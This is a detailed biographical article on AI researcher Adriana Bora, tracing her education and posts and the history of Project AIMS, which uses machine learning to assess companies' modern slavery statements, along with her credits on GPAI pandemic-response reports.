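# Adriana Bora: career and work in AI policy

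## Education, posts and dates in her profile pages

Adriana Eufrosina Bora is a Romanian-born researcher who works on artificial intelligence and human rights. Her best-known work is Project AIMS (Artificial Intelligence against Modern Slavery), which uses machine learning to check what large companies publish about forced labour. She began it as a master's student, managed it at the think tank The Future Society, and then led it at Mila, the Quebec AI Institute in Montreal, while taking a doctorate in Brisbane. By 2026 she was a researcher at Monash University in Australia.

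The project exists because of Modern Slavery Acts, which Britain introduced in 2015 and Australia in 2018. These laws require large companies to publish a statement on what they do about forced labour in their operations and supply chains. In Australia, companies must report every year if their annual consolidated revenue is at least A$100 million, according to the University of Sydney. The laws produce a great deal of text, and there are few people to read it. *AIMS*, the project page of Queensland University of Technology (QUT), where Bora took her doctorate, gives estimates of 12,000 to 17,000 British statements a year and about 3,500 from Australia's first reporting cycles.

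Bora thinks this backlog undermines the laws. She argued in a 2023 news profile, InQueensland's *How this Brisbane mathematician uses AI to tell the crooks*, that companies had no incentive to improve while they knew nobody had the time or technology to hold them to account. The law may be changing. Liu (2026), in *Australian companies to face fines and criminal action*, reported in July 2026 that under a federal government plan, companies above the A$100 million threshold could soon face fines and criminal charges for failing to prevent modern slavery.

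Bora worked on the first phase of AIMS at The Future Society, a non-profit AI governance think tank based in the United States and Europe. In *The Future Society*, its listing on Idealist, a site for non-profit organisations, it says its mission is to align AI "through better governance", by which it means laws, regulations, voluntary standards and company policies. Nicolas Miailhe co-founded it at the Harvard Kennedy School in 2014 and was its chief executive until December 2023, according to the Foresight Institute's *Nicolas Miailhe*. He has since co-founded PRISM Eval, a Paris company that evaluates advanced AI models.

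Some of the think tank's work was for the Global Partnership on AI (GPAI), an intergovernmental initiative launched in June 2020. GPAI's expert working groups commissioned reports from The Future Society, and some of those reports credit Bora. Miailhe was also an appointed GPAI expert and represented civil society on its Steering Committee, according to the OECD's *Nicolas Miailhe*.

### Education

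Bora came to machine learning from the social sciences. Mila's staff profile, *Adriana Eufrosina Bora*, gives the fullest account of her studies. It lists a diploma in International Relations and Advanced Quantitative Methods from the University of Essex, a period of study at the University of Hong Kong, and a master's degree in International Public Management from the Paris School of International Affairs at Sciences Po. It lists no qualification from Hong Kong, so her time there was probably an exchange or a visiting period. The profile gives no years for any of the three.

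Bora's master's degree can be dated roughly, because AIMS grew out of her thesis. Mila's project page, *AI against Modern Slavery (AIMS)*, dates the start of the project within that thesis to 2020–2021. Those years look slightly late, because the anti-slavery organisation Walk Free announced its funding for AIMS in a press release of 15 June 2020, *Artificial intelligence to assist in the fight against modern slavery*. They may simply be the years of the project's first phase, which QUT gives as 2020–2021. If the project did begin in the thesis, Bora was working on the thesis by the first half of 2020 at the latest.

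Miailhe taught AI governance at the same Paris school. Neither his profile nor hers gives dates for his teaching or her degree, and there is no other evidence that they met there.

Her doctorate is better documented. QUT's Centre for Data Science awarded her a PhD scholarship, and she belonged to the School of Mathematical Sciences. Her supervisors were Kerrie Mengersen, who directed the Centre for Data Science, and Melissa Bull, who directed QUT's Centre for Justice. The pairing suits a project that is half statistics and half deciding what a company's statement ought to contain. It also explains why people label her differently. InQueensland called her a "Brisbane mathematician" in a headline, while the notice for a Meetup talk on AIMS described her as "a social scientist learning AI". The second label fits her degrees much better, and QUT also calls her a social scientist.

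She had started the doctorate by 16 March 2022, when the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence, a UNESCO-affiliated body in Ljubljana, announced a prize for her and called her a QUT PhD candidate (IRCAI 2022). She was still a candidate on 22 November 2022, the date of a QUT submission to the government's review of the Australian Act, and in March 2023, when InQueensland profiled her. The University of Melbourne's *Adriana Bora*, a speaker page for a 2025 conference, describes her as having "recently finished" a PhD in applied AI, so she completed it in 2025 or not long before. Her profiles give neither the thesis title nor the date of the award.

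Mila's profile, the Melbourne page, the Scottish AI Summit's *Adriana Bora* from 2023 and a talk announcement from Sorbonne University share whole sentences. All four tie her prize to "SDG 8, Target 8.7", the United Nations target on ending forced labour. Conference organisers usually ask a speaker for a biography and publish it unchanged, so these pages are very probably copies of one text that Bora or someone at Mila wrote, and they count as one source.

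Bora's profile text is fairly reliable on some points. People seldom invent degrees on a page that their own employer hosts, and a text that a researcher circulates for years is good evidence of how she wants others to see her field. Bora's wording hardly changes. She gives her expertise as "using technology against modern slavery" and her method as machine learning applied to company reports. QUT, which paid for her doctorate, separately confirms it.

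### Posts and their dates

Her job at The Future Society is the least clearly dated of her posts. The World Economic Forum's author page, *Adriana Bora*, lists her as an AI policy researcher and project manager at The Future Society. Aspen Digital's *Adriana Bora*, the most recent of her profiles, places the job before her time at Mila. Neither page gives a start or end date. The Forum's page has a 2024 copyright line, but that applies to the website, not her employment.

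QUT and Walk Free's press release both date the partnership between Bora, The Future Society and Walk Free to 2020, but that is the year of an agreement with a funder, and Bora could have joined the think tank earlier. An explanatory document on the prize from IRCAI, dated March 2022, gives her Future Society email address for readers who want a copy of a technical evaluation. The prize announcement that month called her a doctoral candidate in Brisbane, so the two affiliations overlapped, though an email address is weaker evidence than a staff list because an account can stay active after a contract ends. A stay from about 2019 to 2023 would fit all this, but neither year has a dated source.

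Her roles at Mila and QUT also overlapped, and more closely, because she worked on the same project, AIMS, at both. Sorbonne's announcement described AIMS as continuing through her PhD at QUT, in collaboration with Mila. The Scottish AI Summit introduced her in 2023 as both Mila's project lead and a QUT candidate, and the Melbourne page still listed her as project lead in 2025. In October 2025 she spoke in Brisbane alongside Mengersen, her former supervisor. The programme for that session, SciDataCon's *Leveraging Data Science and AI to Eradicate Modern Slavery* (2025), listed her under QUT and did not mention Mila. The research from these years includes AIMS.au, a labelled dataset of Australian statements, and AIMSCheck, a study of language models that help people review statements from three countries.

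Aspen Digital's profile, by contrast, describes the Mila post in the past tense and Monash in the present. The profile is undated, but it mentions a collaboration between Monash and the Office of the Australian Anti-Slavery Commissioner. Monash University's *Adoption of international standards in modern slavery statements* records that the university's Centre for Financial Studies signed an agreement with that office in May 2026. If this is the same collaboration, the profile dates from around then or later.

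The table sets out how far each post can be dated.

| Role | Organisation | Dates that the evidence supports |
|---|---|---|
| AI policy researcher and project manager | The Future Society | Working with it by 2020 (QUT); an email address there in March 2022 (IRCAI); start and end unknown |
| Doctoral candidate | QUT | By March 2022 (IRCAI); "recently finished" in 2025 (University of Melbourne) |
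| Project lead, AIMS | Mila | By 2023 (Scottish AI Summit); still in post in 2025 (University of Melbourne); a past post by 2026 (Aspen Digital) |
| Adviser | Public Safety Canada | "Recently", in a profile of about 2026 (Aspen Digital) |
| AI and modern slavery researcher | Monash University | In post by 2026; start unknown (Aspen Digital) |
| AI project adviser | Monash and the Anti-Slavery Commissioner's office | Agreement of May 2026 (Monash University); her role from Aspen Digital |
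| Member, AI Governance Expert Advisory Panel | Governance Institute of Australia | A member by 2026; start unknown (Aspen Digital) |

The later rows show a shift from building AI tools to advising a government on their use. Aspen Digital says her advice to Public Safety Canada concerns the risks and readiness of an AI-enabled system for assessing legal compliance, which a government has to consider before it uses a tool like hers. The department receives companies' reports under Canada's own law on forced labour in supply chains, and according to Mila, about 6,000 arrived in the first reporting cycle. Aspen Digital does not name the system or the law it would apply to.

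The Monash collaboration is closer to her earlier research. Under the agreement, the university's researchers will search modern slavery statements for references to the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights and the OECD's standards for responsible business. They will then judge from companies' disclosures whether the companies follow those standards when checking their suppliers. The Commissioner's office wants to use the findings to promote good practice and help strengthen the Australian Act. Bora's title of project adviser suggests that somebody else leads the work. The evidence for that title, the Canadian advice and the seat on the Governance Institute's panel is Aspen Digital's short biography, and a second source for each would be useful.

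### Awards, memberships and shared credit

The March 2022 prize was the IRCAI AI Award for 2021, the first that IRCAI gave. IRCAI intended the award to highlight individuals who apply AI to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, and it accepted nominations from all regions. Bora's profiles usually call it a UNESCO award, which slightly overstates UNESCO's role. IRCAI works "under the auspices of UNESCO" as a Category II centre, UNESCO's term for an institute that is associated with it but legally separate.

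In 2022 she was also on a list of 20 "Rising Stars in AI Ethics" and in the science category of a list of the "Top 100 Romanians Living Abroad". Her profiles do not name the compiler of either list, so it is hard to judge how selective they were.

Mila's profile lists Bora as Queensland community lead of Women in AI Australia, which works to bring more women into the field. Her Sorbonne profile also lists her as a member of Code 8.7, a network named after the UN target on forced labour, and of a task force on modern slavery at the *MIT Computational Law Report*. In a student profile for QUT, she stressed the need to build ethical considerations into the design of AI projects. That concern has since become more central to her work through the Canadian advice and the Governance Institute panel.

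None of this shows what Bora personally did in joint work. IRCAI gave its award to her by name, whereas QUT counts the same award among the outcomes of the project's first phase. Mila lists the World Bank, MIT, Oxford University and the accounting firm EY among the partners in her "research portfolio" but does not say whether she ran a study with them, contributed a chapter or sat on a panel. *Submission to the Review of Australia's Modern Slavery Act 2018* (O'Brien, Coneybeer and colleagues, 2022), a QUT submission from November 2022, lists Bora fifth of ten authors. QUT says that the submission used findings from AIMS, so she probably supplied those, but the list does not show who contributed what.

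Bora's profiles describe her as leading or managing AIMS as a whole. TWIML AI's *Edgar Rootalu*, a profile on a machine-learning podcast's website, describes Rootalu as the data science associate at The Future Society who was "leading the engineering" for the project. Both can be accurate, since one person can direct a project while another writes most of its code, but the profiles don't show who chose the methods.

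## Project AIMS at The Future Society

Project AIMS grew out of Bora's 2019 master's thesis, *Using augmented intelligence in accelerating the eradication of modern slavery* (cited in Bora, St-Charles and colleagues, *AIMS.au*, 2025). For the thesis, she ran topic modelling on British modern slavery statements. Topic modelling software groups words that tend to appear together, so a researcher can see which themes recur across thousands of documents without anyone labelling them first.

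The method is useful for following trends in what companies write about, but much less useful for judging a single company, because a vague promise and a concrete action can use nearly the same words. Bora and colleagues make this criticism themselves, and it explains why the project had to move on to something else. According to IRCAI, The Future Society's work started from an "initial prototype" that Bora had built. The prototype probably came out of the thesis, though IRCAI doesn't say so.

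The partnership with Walk Free almost certainly began in 2020. Mila's older project page and QUT's page both give that year. Mila's current page gives 2019, but it seems to have swapped the dates of the thesis and the partnership. The partners' own paper dates the project's launch to May 2020, a month before Walk Free announced it, and QUT lists code notebooks that begin in April 2020.

### The partners

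Walk Free paid for the project and designed the questions that the software would use to assess each statement. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, a non-profit that tracks companies' conduct, supplied the statements from its Modern Slavery Registry. WikiRate, a non-profit platform where volunteers gather data on companies, supplied statements that people had already assessed. The Future Society did the machine learning. Mila's part in this phase was a technical evaluation, dated 2022. Mila later hosted the project's second phase, so its evaluation was not fully independent.

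Walk Free and WikiRate's 2018 study, done by hand and the largest at the time, covered just over 900 statements and took almost two years. Katharine Bryant, Walk Free's European engagement lead, said in the organisation's announcement that the tool would speed up this analysis and free her teams to investigate particular sectors.

*AI against Modern Slavery* (Weinberg, Bora and colleagues, 2020), the project's main paper, has ten authors, with Weinberg listed first and Bora second. Six were from The Future Society: Nyasha Weinberg, Bora, Edgar Rootalu, Karyna Bikziantieieva, Yolanda Lannquist and Nicolas Miailhe. Bryant and Francisca Sassetti were from Walk Free, Laureen van Breen from WikiRate and Patricia Carrier from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The acknowledgments in Walk Free's illustrated edition of the paper (2020) list the same ten people but don't specify who did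 what. Bora's is the only Future Society email address on the paper, so she was probably the think tank's contact for the project.

### Collecting the statements

The paper sets out a four-stage plan. The partners would gather the statements and extract their text, use software to label more of them, train a classifier on the labels, and publish the results with a free public tool. In the paper, "phase one" means only the gathering and extraction, but Mila and QUT later used the term for all of the work at The Future Society.

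The registry held about 17,000 links to statements, but the project's software could open only 12,005 of them. Most of the failures were PDFs. Weinberg and colleagues counted 4,585 failures among roughly 10,700 PDF links, or about 43%, and 328 among web pages, or about 5%. Links failed because companies had redesigned their websites, moved files or blocked automated downloads. Some links opened a page listing several years of statements, and the software saved the text of the list instead of a statement.

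Text inside pictures was a smaller problem. The team found meaningful images, such as risk charts and supply chain diagrams, in 237 of 6,092 PDF statements and 96 of 5,903 web statements. They gave the example of a heatmap that used colours to mark bananas and prawns as the products most at risk. The software would have needed extra code to read those colours.

It isn't clear how many statements the project had in the end. Bora and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the first phase examined 16,000, compared with 12,005 in the earlier paper. The team may have recovered more files later, or the larger figure may be the size of the registry, which Walk Free put at over 16,000 in June 2020.

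### From the law to a label

Walk Free wrote its questions, which the project called metrics, to match the UK Act and the British government's guidance on it. The project had 18 metrics in the 2020 paper and 16 by the time of IRCAI's award in 2022, and neither source explains the change. IRCAI's three examples are whether the statement is signed, whether the board of directors approved it, and whether the company has a way for people to report suspected slavery.

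The project then held a "semantic workshop," where researchers who had spent years working with the metrics listed keywords for each one. The software searched the statements for these keywords to find the passage that answered each question, so that a person or a classifier could judge that passage instead of the whole document.

Keywords were not enough even for board approval, which looks like the easiest metric. IRCAI did not publish the workshop's keyword list, but "approved" and "board" would be obvious choices. Both words appear in "Our code of conduct was approved by the board", which is not about the modern slavery statement. "The ethics board approved the publication of this statement" is closer, but an ethics board may not be the company's governing body. "Approval was received for this statement" leaves out who gave the approval. A statement would clearly pass if it named the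 board and confirmed that the board had approved it, ideally with a date.

Bora and colleagues invented these sentences, modelled on real ones, to train the people who labelled Australian statements in the second phase. The same difficulty arises under the British law, which also requires a company's governing body to approve the statement.

A classifier learns the difference from examples that people have already judged. WikiRate's volunteers had assessed about 2,400 of 16,000 statements (15%). The project planned to add to these labels through weak supervision, in which people write rough labelling rules and software applies them to the unlabelled documents. The finished tool would also send its answers to WikiRate, where people could keep checking them.

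### The classification experiments

The project began with a simplified task. For each metric, a classifier had to identify which statements addressed the subject, regardless of what they said about it. A statement saying that the board had not yet given its approval would count as addressing approval. According to IRCAI, the team wanted to see how hard the problem was and hoped that this rough sorting would make further labelling easier.

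It tried four methods:

- Labelling functions in Snorkel, a software framework for weak supervision that combines many imperfect rules into one set of labels.
- Hand-written rules together with a random forest, which takes a vote among many decision trees.
- A hierarchical attention network, a neural network that weighs the words in each sentence and then the sentences in the document.
- A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, working from the comments that WikiRate's volunteers had left.

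The team then tried to predict the label that the volunteers had given each statement for the full approval metric. This was a multi-class task, with more than two possible labels.

IRCAI published no scores for these experiments, so the public account doesn't show which method worked best or whether any worked well. For details, IRCAI refers readers to a chapter of Mila's evaluation, available only on request.

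The best guide to the results is therefore the critical description that Bora and colleagues gave five years after the launch. The approval classifiers relied on the volunteers' comments, summaries built from keywords and counts of short word sequences, which made the approach hard to extend to large numbers of statements. Relying on comments seems a particular problem, because the tool was meant for statements that no volunteer had read, and these had no comments. The labels were also poor. The project team concluded that any successor would need a stricter labelling process, and the one used in the second phase took over a year and a half.

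The first phase produced code and lessons. QUT and Mila list the open-source notebooks and the paper among its outcomes, but neither lists the public tool planned for the final stage. In a talk announcement, Sorbonne University calls the work a "first exploration", which seems accurate.

### The figures for speed and accuracy

A report on responsible AI that The Future Society produced for GPAI in late 2020 lists two "specific metrics for the tool" in its entry on AIMS: a 90% cut in the time needed to assess a statement, and 90% accuracy, up from the prototype's 68% baseline.

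At about an hour each, 16,000 statements would have taken 16,000 hours, or roughly ten people working full-time for a year. A 90% cut would have reduced this to six minutes a statement, or 1,600 hours, which one person could have done in a year. An hour per statement may be too low an estimate. In an Australian project called Domus 8.7, seventy interns spent more than 5,000 hours on 1,500 statements, or over three hours per statement.

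Both 90% figures were almost certainly targets. AIMS was still in its prototype phase, according to the same entry. In the paper they presented in November 2020, the partners described a project that was still collecting statements and had yet to train its main classifier. The report also lists another project's goal as a metric, a sensitivity of "at least" 80% for a Mexican eye-disease system. If AIMS had later reached 90%, Bora and her co-authors would have had good reason to report it in 2025, but they wrote about poor labels instead.

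The 68% appears to be a measured result, but it is hard to interpret because the entry omits which metric the prototype answered and how many statements it was tested on. If 68% of the test statements had board approval, a program that always answered "yes" would also have scored 68%.

If the 90% accuracy figure applied to each of 16 metrics, the tool would still get 1.6 answers wrong per statement on average, or about 25,600 across 16,000 statements. Somebody would have to find those errors before accusing a company of anything, so the plan for human checking on WikiRate was sensible.

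Others have since reached the speed AIMS was aiming for. *Anti-Slavery Intelligence (ASI)*, a paper in Lancaster University's repository, describes a deployed system that uses Google's Gemini models to check statements against 48 criteria. The system cuts an initial assessment from several hours to about five minutes. On 95 expert-labelled statements, it scored 0.86 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both false alarms and missed items.

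The GPAI report also calls AIMS "the first AI tool" for analysing these statements at scale. This is doubtful because TISCreport, another organisation that collects the statements, said in CEO Review's *2019 Modern Slavery Act update* that it was already using AI to check them for basic compliance.

### Requests to governments and companies

The most practical product of the first phase was a set of requests prompted by the failed downloads. The partners presented them at a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence in November 2020, after discussions with the UK Home Office and the Australian Border Force. They released the illustrated edition in May 2021, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Artificial Intelligence Against Modern Slavery report explores challenges and opportunities* (2021).

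Weinberg and colleagues asked governments to publish an up-to-date list of every company that has to report, including subsidiaries. Britain had no such list, so nobody could be certain which companies had failed to report. They also wanted each government to keep a single registry where companies would have to file their statements in a consistent format and old statements would stay available. Each statement, they recommended, should show its date and the period it covers.

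The partners' most ambitious request was for a law requiring modern slavery statements to be machine-readable, in a structured format such as XML rather than PDF. The European Union had already introduced a digital format for companies' financial statements, and the partners saw no reason to treat modern slavery statements differently.

The requests to companies were easier to meet. Companies were asked to put their statements on their homepages, at a web address that includes the year, and to explain in words whatever the charts show. They were also asked to file each statement with the registry and keep earlier ones online.

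Australia had just opened a central register when the paper came out, so it had already met part of the second request. There was less progress on the format request. When Bora and colleagues collected Australian statements in April 2023, they were still working from PDFs, and they left out the fully scanned ones to avoid text extraction errors.

Bora was still making the same case that year at a roundtable, which Khan (2023) wrote up for the United Nations University in *Artificial Intelligence*. She advised regulators who wanted an AI tool to make sure first that software could read the statements. She also told them to decide what the tool should produce, who would use it and whether those people could maintain it. Her advice seems to draw on a year of difficult work with PDFs.

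She does not seem to have made the argument in an article for the World Economic Forum, as her author page there lists none.

### What a statement can show

AIMS checks companies' statements, and a company can publish a fully compliant statement while its suppliers use forced labour. Two of IRCAI's three example metrics cover only whether the statement is signed and whether the board approved it. The third covers whether a reporting channel exists but doesn't measure whether workers dare to use it.

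The other participants at the 2023 roundtable raised this problem too, and warned investors not to rely on the statements alone when checking companies. Steve Young of Lancaster University presented a manual analysis of 100 British statements, which showed that they focused on policies and gave little detail on risk assessments or measurable results. Khan also reports that agencies that rate companies on social issues may mark them down for controversies. This gives a company that finds forced labour among its suppliers a reason to keep quiet about it, and it could then look better than a competitor that is more honest.

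Some methods look more directly at what companies do. Khan gives the example of Global Fishing Watch, which uses machine learning to spot fishing boats that switch off their location signals, a possible sign of illegal activity such as forced labour. The evidence comes from the boats' behaviour rather than from anything their owners write.

Still, some failures are visible in the statements themselves. Bora and colleagues cite a 2022 review in which experts read statements from 92 companies reporting under the Australian Act. Most did not meet the basic reporting requirements, and only a third gave evidence of some effective action. Over half of the promises companies made in earlier statements were unfulfilled in later ones. Readers can find these broken promises by comparing statements from consecutive years, and software could help do this for every company.

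The project's backers answer the objection mostly implicitly, by presenting the statements as a way to put pressure on companies. Miailhe said in Walk Free's announcement that the aim was to help civil society and legislators "hold businesses and governments to account". According to Sorbonne's notice, earlier studies covered only a few hundred statements each, whereas AI would make it possible to analyse all of them. In a 2023 article on Bora's research, QUT said that the analysis could identify the companies that do well and prompt the others to improve.

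This approach is reasonable for enforcing the reporting laws, which are about documents, but weaker for reducing forced labour. Companies that know the metrics can learn to write statements that satisfy them, and better statements may not change anything at their suppliers. In the first phase, the project collected statements and experimented with classifiers, but it did not test whether closer scrutiny changes how companies treat the workers in their supply chains.

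## Her name in the credits of GPAI reports

Bora's GPAI credits come from one project, a catalogue of AI systems for fighting pandemics that The Future Society built in 2021. *AI-Powered Immediate Response to Pandemics* (Curtis, Bora and colleagues, 2021), the project's interim report, gives her title as analyst. She was not on the teams that produced The Future Society's two GPAI reports of December 2020, although one of them identified Project AIMS as a promising initiative.

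### The two reports of December 2020

Two groups of GPAI's experts hired The Future Society, a think tank, to survey their fields in time for the experts' first plenary in December 2020. The think tank had about two months for each survey.

The Future Society wrote *Areas for future action in the responsible AI ecosystem* for the working group on responsible AI. The report catalogued 214 initiatives, from ethics guidelines to working software, and analysed 30 of them. Niki Iliadis managed the project and Nicolas Miailhe was research director.

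The subgroup on pandemic response wanted a similar survey of AI used against COVID-19. In *Responsible AI in Pandemic Response*, The Future Society identified 93 initiatives and scored the 84 that were tools or platforms. It shortlisted the 30 highest-scoring ones and added six more to fill gaps. Sacha Alanoca managed this project, Samuel Curtis was lead analyst and Miailhe was again research director.

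Each team had eight members, and five people worked on both. Of the think tank's six authors on the main AIMS paper, only Miailhe was on either GPAI team. The AIMS partners presented that paper in the middle of the GPAI work, so the think tank probably had its staff on different projects. Bora's absence from the GPAI teams therefore doesn't mean that she hadn't joined the think tank yet.

### How AIMS got onto the list of 30

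To choose the 30 initiatives, The Future Society first gave each of the 214 up to five points for its potential to contribute to GPAI's aims and up to five for diversity and inclusiveness. The 64 that scored at least seven out of ten went on to a closer assessment, which added effectiveness and maturity as criteria. Initiatives then needed more than 15 out of 20, and 35 qualified. The team dropped five of these because they were too similar to higher-scoring ones.

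AIMS must therefore have averaged more than 3.75 out of five, even though one criterion was maturity and AIMS was still a prototype. That criterion also covered potential for adoption, which may have helped, because AIMS could spread to other countries, according to its entry. The entry doesn't include scores, so it isn't clear how AIMS scored on each criterion.

The Future Society was also judging its own project. The entry lists it as one of the four organisations behind AIMS, and Miailhe, who directed the research for the report, also co-wrote the AIMS paper. The report's examples of an outcome include AIMS's own goal, a cheaper way to check modern slavery statements.

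GPAI's steering committee commented on the method, and readers could see The Future Society's name in the entry, so there were some safeguards. Still, a place on the list is weak evidence that AIMS was a good project. The entry calls AIMS effective mainly because it had built a prototype.

The Future Society wanted the list to be a varied sample, not a ranking of the best projects in the field. The other 29 initiatives included the Asilomar AI Principles (guidelines from a 2017 conference) and the European Commission's checklist for trustworthy AI. Only 52 of the 214 initiatives were applied projects for social good, so a project like AIMS would have added variety.

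Bora may have helped with the entry without being on the team. The Future Society sent a questionnaire to people at all 30 initiatives, and 25 replied. If AIMS was one of the 25, she was an obvious person to answer, since she was probably the think tank's contact for the project.

### The living repository

The pandemic report had recommended a central portal for research and small task forces for urgent problems. GPAI acted on both ideas in June 2021 with a new project, led by Michael O'Sullivan of the University of Auckland and Paul Suetens of KU Leuven. Suetens and Alice Oh, the pandemic group's co-chairs, invited bids in *GPAI's AI and Pandemic Response Working Group work in 2021* (2021). They wanted an updated catalogue and an evaluation that would pick one to three initiatives for GPAI to support. The Future Society won the contract.

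The catalogue was an online spreadsheet, called a "living repository" because the think tank intended to keep it open to everyone and update it regularly. The Future Society took some systems from its 2020 report, searched for others and asked developers to describe their own in an online questionnaire, which it announced in *Survey* (2021). It collected 66 systems in total.

The team described them all with the same framework, which came from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy. The framework divides an AI system into four parts: context of use, data and input, model, and task and output. Each part covers more specific questions, such as who the users are, how the developers trained the model and how much the system does without a human.

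The OECD framework described systems well but could not show whether they had helped anyone. The Future Society and GPAI's experts therefore added questions about each system's purpose, beneficiaries and data. They also looked at how well it had performed and what had kept people from using it, according to *Three takeaways from classifying AI systems designed to fight the COVID-19 pandemic*, a post The Future Society published on the OECD's AI policy site in April 2022. The team found the framework reliable overall and reported a few weaknesses to the OECD.

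GPAI's experts, through their Immediate Response Committee, cut the 66 systems to 26, and then to 11 candidates for partnership. They considered whether each system could be used more widely and whether it would help in this pandemic or a later one. The Future Society wrote summaries of the 11 for GPAI's November 2021 summit and planned another 15 for early 2022.

These summaries are quite technical. One covers the C-19 Index, which estimates a person's risk of severe illness. On 14,000 COVID-19 cases in New York, its simplest version scored 0.731 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. Two versions that used more medical information scored 0.810. The summary warns that the developers trained the index on other respiratory infections instead of COVID-19 cases and left out everyone under 18.

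Some of the 11 were odd candidates for partnership:

- COVI was a contact-tracing app from Mila, where Bora later led AIMS. The Canadian government had already rejected it in favour of an app that collected less personal data, yet the summary gives it "a high potential to scale" to other places.
- GeoSpark Analytics had a dashboard that tracked news of outbreaks, but by October 2021 the public could no longer open it.
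- Johns Hopkins University had a model of COVID-19 risk in American counties. The Future Society could not establish whether anyone was using it.
- AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was already so successful that it is hard to see what GPAI could have added.

The committee seems to have given more weight to what a system might do than to whether anyone was using it. The summaries at least describe the problems openly.

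Much of the difficulty was finding reliable information. According to *Three takeaways*, academic groups described their models in detail but rarely said whether anybody used them. Companies did the opposite, "sometimes through exaggerated or false claims". Bora would have recognised this problem from AIMS, which also depended on what organisations chose to publish about themselves.

### Her part in the work

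Curtis and colleagues list five people from The Future Society: Curtis as project manager, Bora as analyst, Rui Wang as senior technical expert, Miailhe as research director and Alanoca as research adviser. Their report includes a figure from 18 October 2021 and was ready for the November summit, so Bora was on a Future Society team that autumn. These dates are better evidence of when she worked there than the email address from March 2022.

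Bora's title in her World Economic Forum profile is "AI policy researcher and project manager". "Project manager" probably refers to her work on AIMS, since Curtis managed the pandemic project.

The other credits give less detail about her work. The pandemic group's annual report for the summit, GPAI (2021), doesn't name her. It thanks The Future Society as an organisation, and its annex lists only the experts on the committee that ran the project. The same report does name two researchers from Mila who supported a separate project on drug discovery.

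A longer list appears in *Artificial intelligence for pandemic resilience*, from CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that served as the secretariat for GPAI's responsible AI work. It names 21 "Phase 1" collaborators, with Bora second after Curtis, but gives no roles. The first five names match the interim report's five in the same order, so CEIMIA probably copied them. The names can't be in order of seniority, because an analyst comes before the research director. The list is good evidence that Bora took part but adds nothing about her rank.

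*Three takeaways* lists her first among five "other contributors", followed by Wang, Bruno Kunzler, Lewis Hammond and Kristy Loke. The July 2021 survey announcement has a similar list of eight people, without Bora or Wang. Bora and Wang may have joined after the survey began, but this is only a guess, because such a list leaves out anyone who wrote the announcement.

GPAI published the final *Summaries of top initiatives* in March 2022. The interim version lists Bora as an analyst, but the team or its roles may have changed in the months between the two versions.

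Analysts on projects like this normally research systems, classify them and draft summaries. Bora probably did some of each, but the interim report doesn't show who wrote which summary, so the favourable view of COVI can't be attributed to her. The committee chose the 11, and she may not have agreed with its choice.

The same caution applies to the opinions in *Three takeaways*. The post argues that developers have too little reason to disclose how their systems work or where people use them, and that new laws and other rules are needed to change this. According to a disclaimer, the opinions are solely those of the authors, and Bora is listed only as a contributor. She may well have agreed, because the AIMS partners had made a similar request when they asked governments for machine-readable statements.

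Bora worked for a contractor that GPAI's experts had hired, which is a more modest role than advising GPAI as an expert. GPAI's *Working Group on Responsible AI* lists Miailhe and Alanoca as members of the responsible AI group, but does not list Bora.

### What became of the project

GPAI merged the pandemic subgroup into the responsible AI group in early 2022, and the project dropped its original plan to find up to three promising systems and help them grow. According to CEIMIA, the project instead worked with several initiatives from the repository to combine their models of how non-drug public health measures, such as closing schools, affect a pandemic.

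GPAI's report *Pandemic Resilience*, published in December 2023, describes how the team built this combined model. The researchers agreed on standard inputs and outputs, adapted each model to them and tested the combination in different places. They fitted it to local data with a genetic algorithm, which tries many settings, keeps the best and mixes them to produce new ones. CEIMIA planned a first pilot in a sub-Saharan African country, and GPAI later published a second report on putting the approach into practice.

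CEIMIA names eleven collaborators on this second phase, none of whom was among the 21 from the first. The Future Society appears only as an organisation. Bora's part in the project therefore seems to have ended with the repository and the summaries. By March 2022, when the summaries came out, she was already working on her doctorate in Brisbane.

GPAI and the OECD partnered in 2024 and now work on AI together under the GPAI name. GPAI no longer updates its old website, and its reports are moving to the AI policy site of the OECD, whose framework Bora's team tested in 2021.

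## Peer-reviewed research at Mila and Queensland University of Technology

Mila and QUT's Centre for Data Science jointly ran the second phase of Project AIMS, which led to two peer-reviewed papers in 2025. *AIMS.au*, the dataset paper, appeared at the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. *AIMSCheck* appeared at the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) conference.

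The team switched from British statements to Australian ones because the Australian Act was the first to set mandatory criteria for statements, while the British law only suggests what they should cover. Bora and colleagues add that the Australian government actively checks whether companies meet their obligations, and that the Act's criteria overlap with those of other countries.

QUT advertised for funders for a planned two-year project. Part of the money came from an Australian government grants programme against modern slavery, managed by the Attorney-General's Department, but neither paper gives the amount. In the programme's second round, thirteen organisations shared A$2.73 million over two years, an average of about A$210,000 each, according to Mark Dreyfus's media release *Funding for the Modern Slavery Grants Program Round Two*. It isn't clear which round funded AIMS.

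The same department monitors companies' reporting and advised the team on how to interpret the Act. That makes the labels more useful to the regulator, but it also means they partly reflect the department's view of what the law requires.

### How people labelled the statements

The Act doesn't say how much detail is enough, so the team turned its criteria into eleven questions that a non-lawyer could answer. Two are whether the company's governing body approved the statement and whether a responsible person signed it. The others cover:

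- which company is reporting
- its structure, its operations and its supply chains (three questions)
- its modern slavery risks
- what it does to reduce those risks, and what it does to remedy actual cases (two questions)
- how it assesses whether its actions work
- how it consulted the companies it owns or controls.

The team left out the Act's final criterion, "any other relevant information", because it was too subjective.

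To label how a company handled remediation, for example, an annotator read the whole statement, answered "yes", "no" or "unclear", and copied out every sentence that supported the answer. Remediation means what a company does once it finds a case of modern slavery. "We established a remediation fund for affected workers and provided support services" counts because it describes specific actions. A company that had done nothing could still write "Remediation actions are a key priority for us", so that sentence does not count. Under the team's guidance, a promise to "directly address violations when needed" does not count either, because it leaves out what the company would do.

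The team collected 8,629 statements from the government's register, and people labelled 5,731 of them. These cover 7,270 companies and other organisations and contain more than 800,000 sentences. The team had first tried language models for the labelling, but the models made things up and misread vague wording.

Most of the annotators were university students and graduates working for a private company, probably Tasq.ai, which Bora and colleagues thank in their conference slides. The contract included clauses on modern slavery and fair treatment, and the team estimates that the company received at least US$18 per hour of work.

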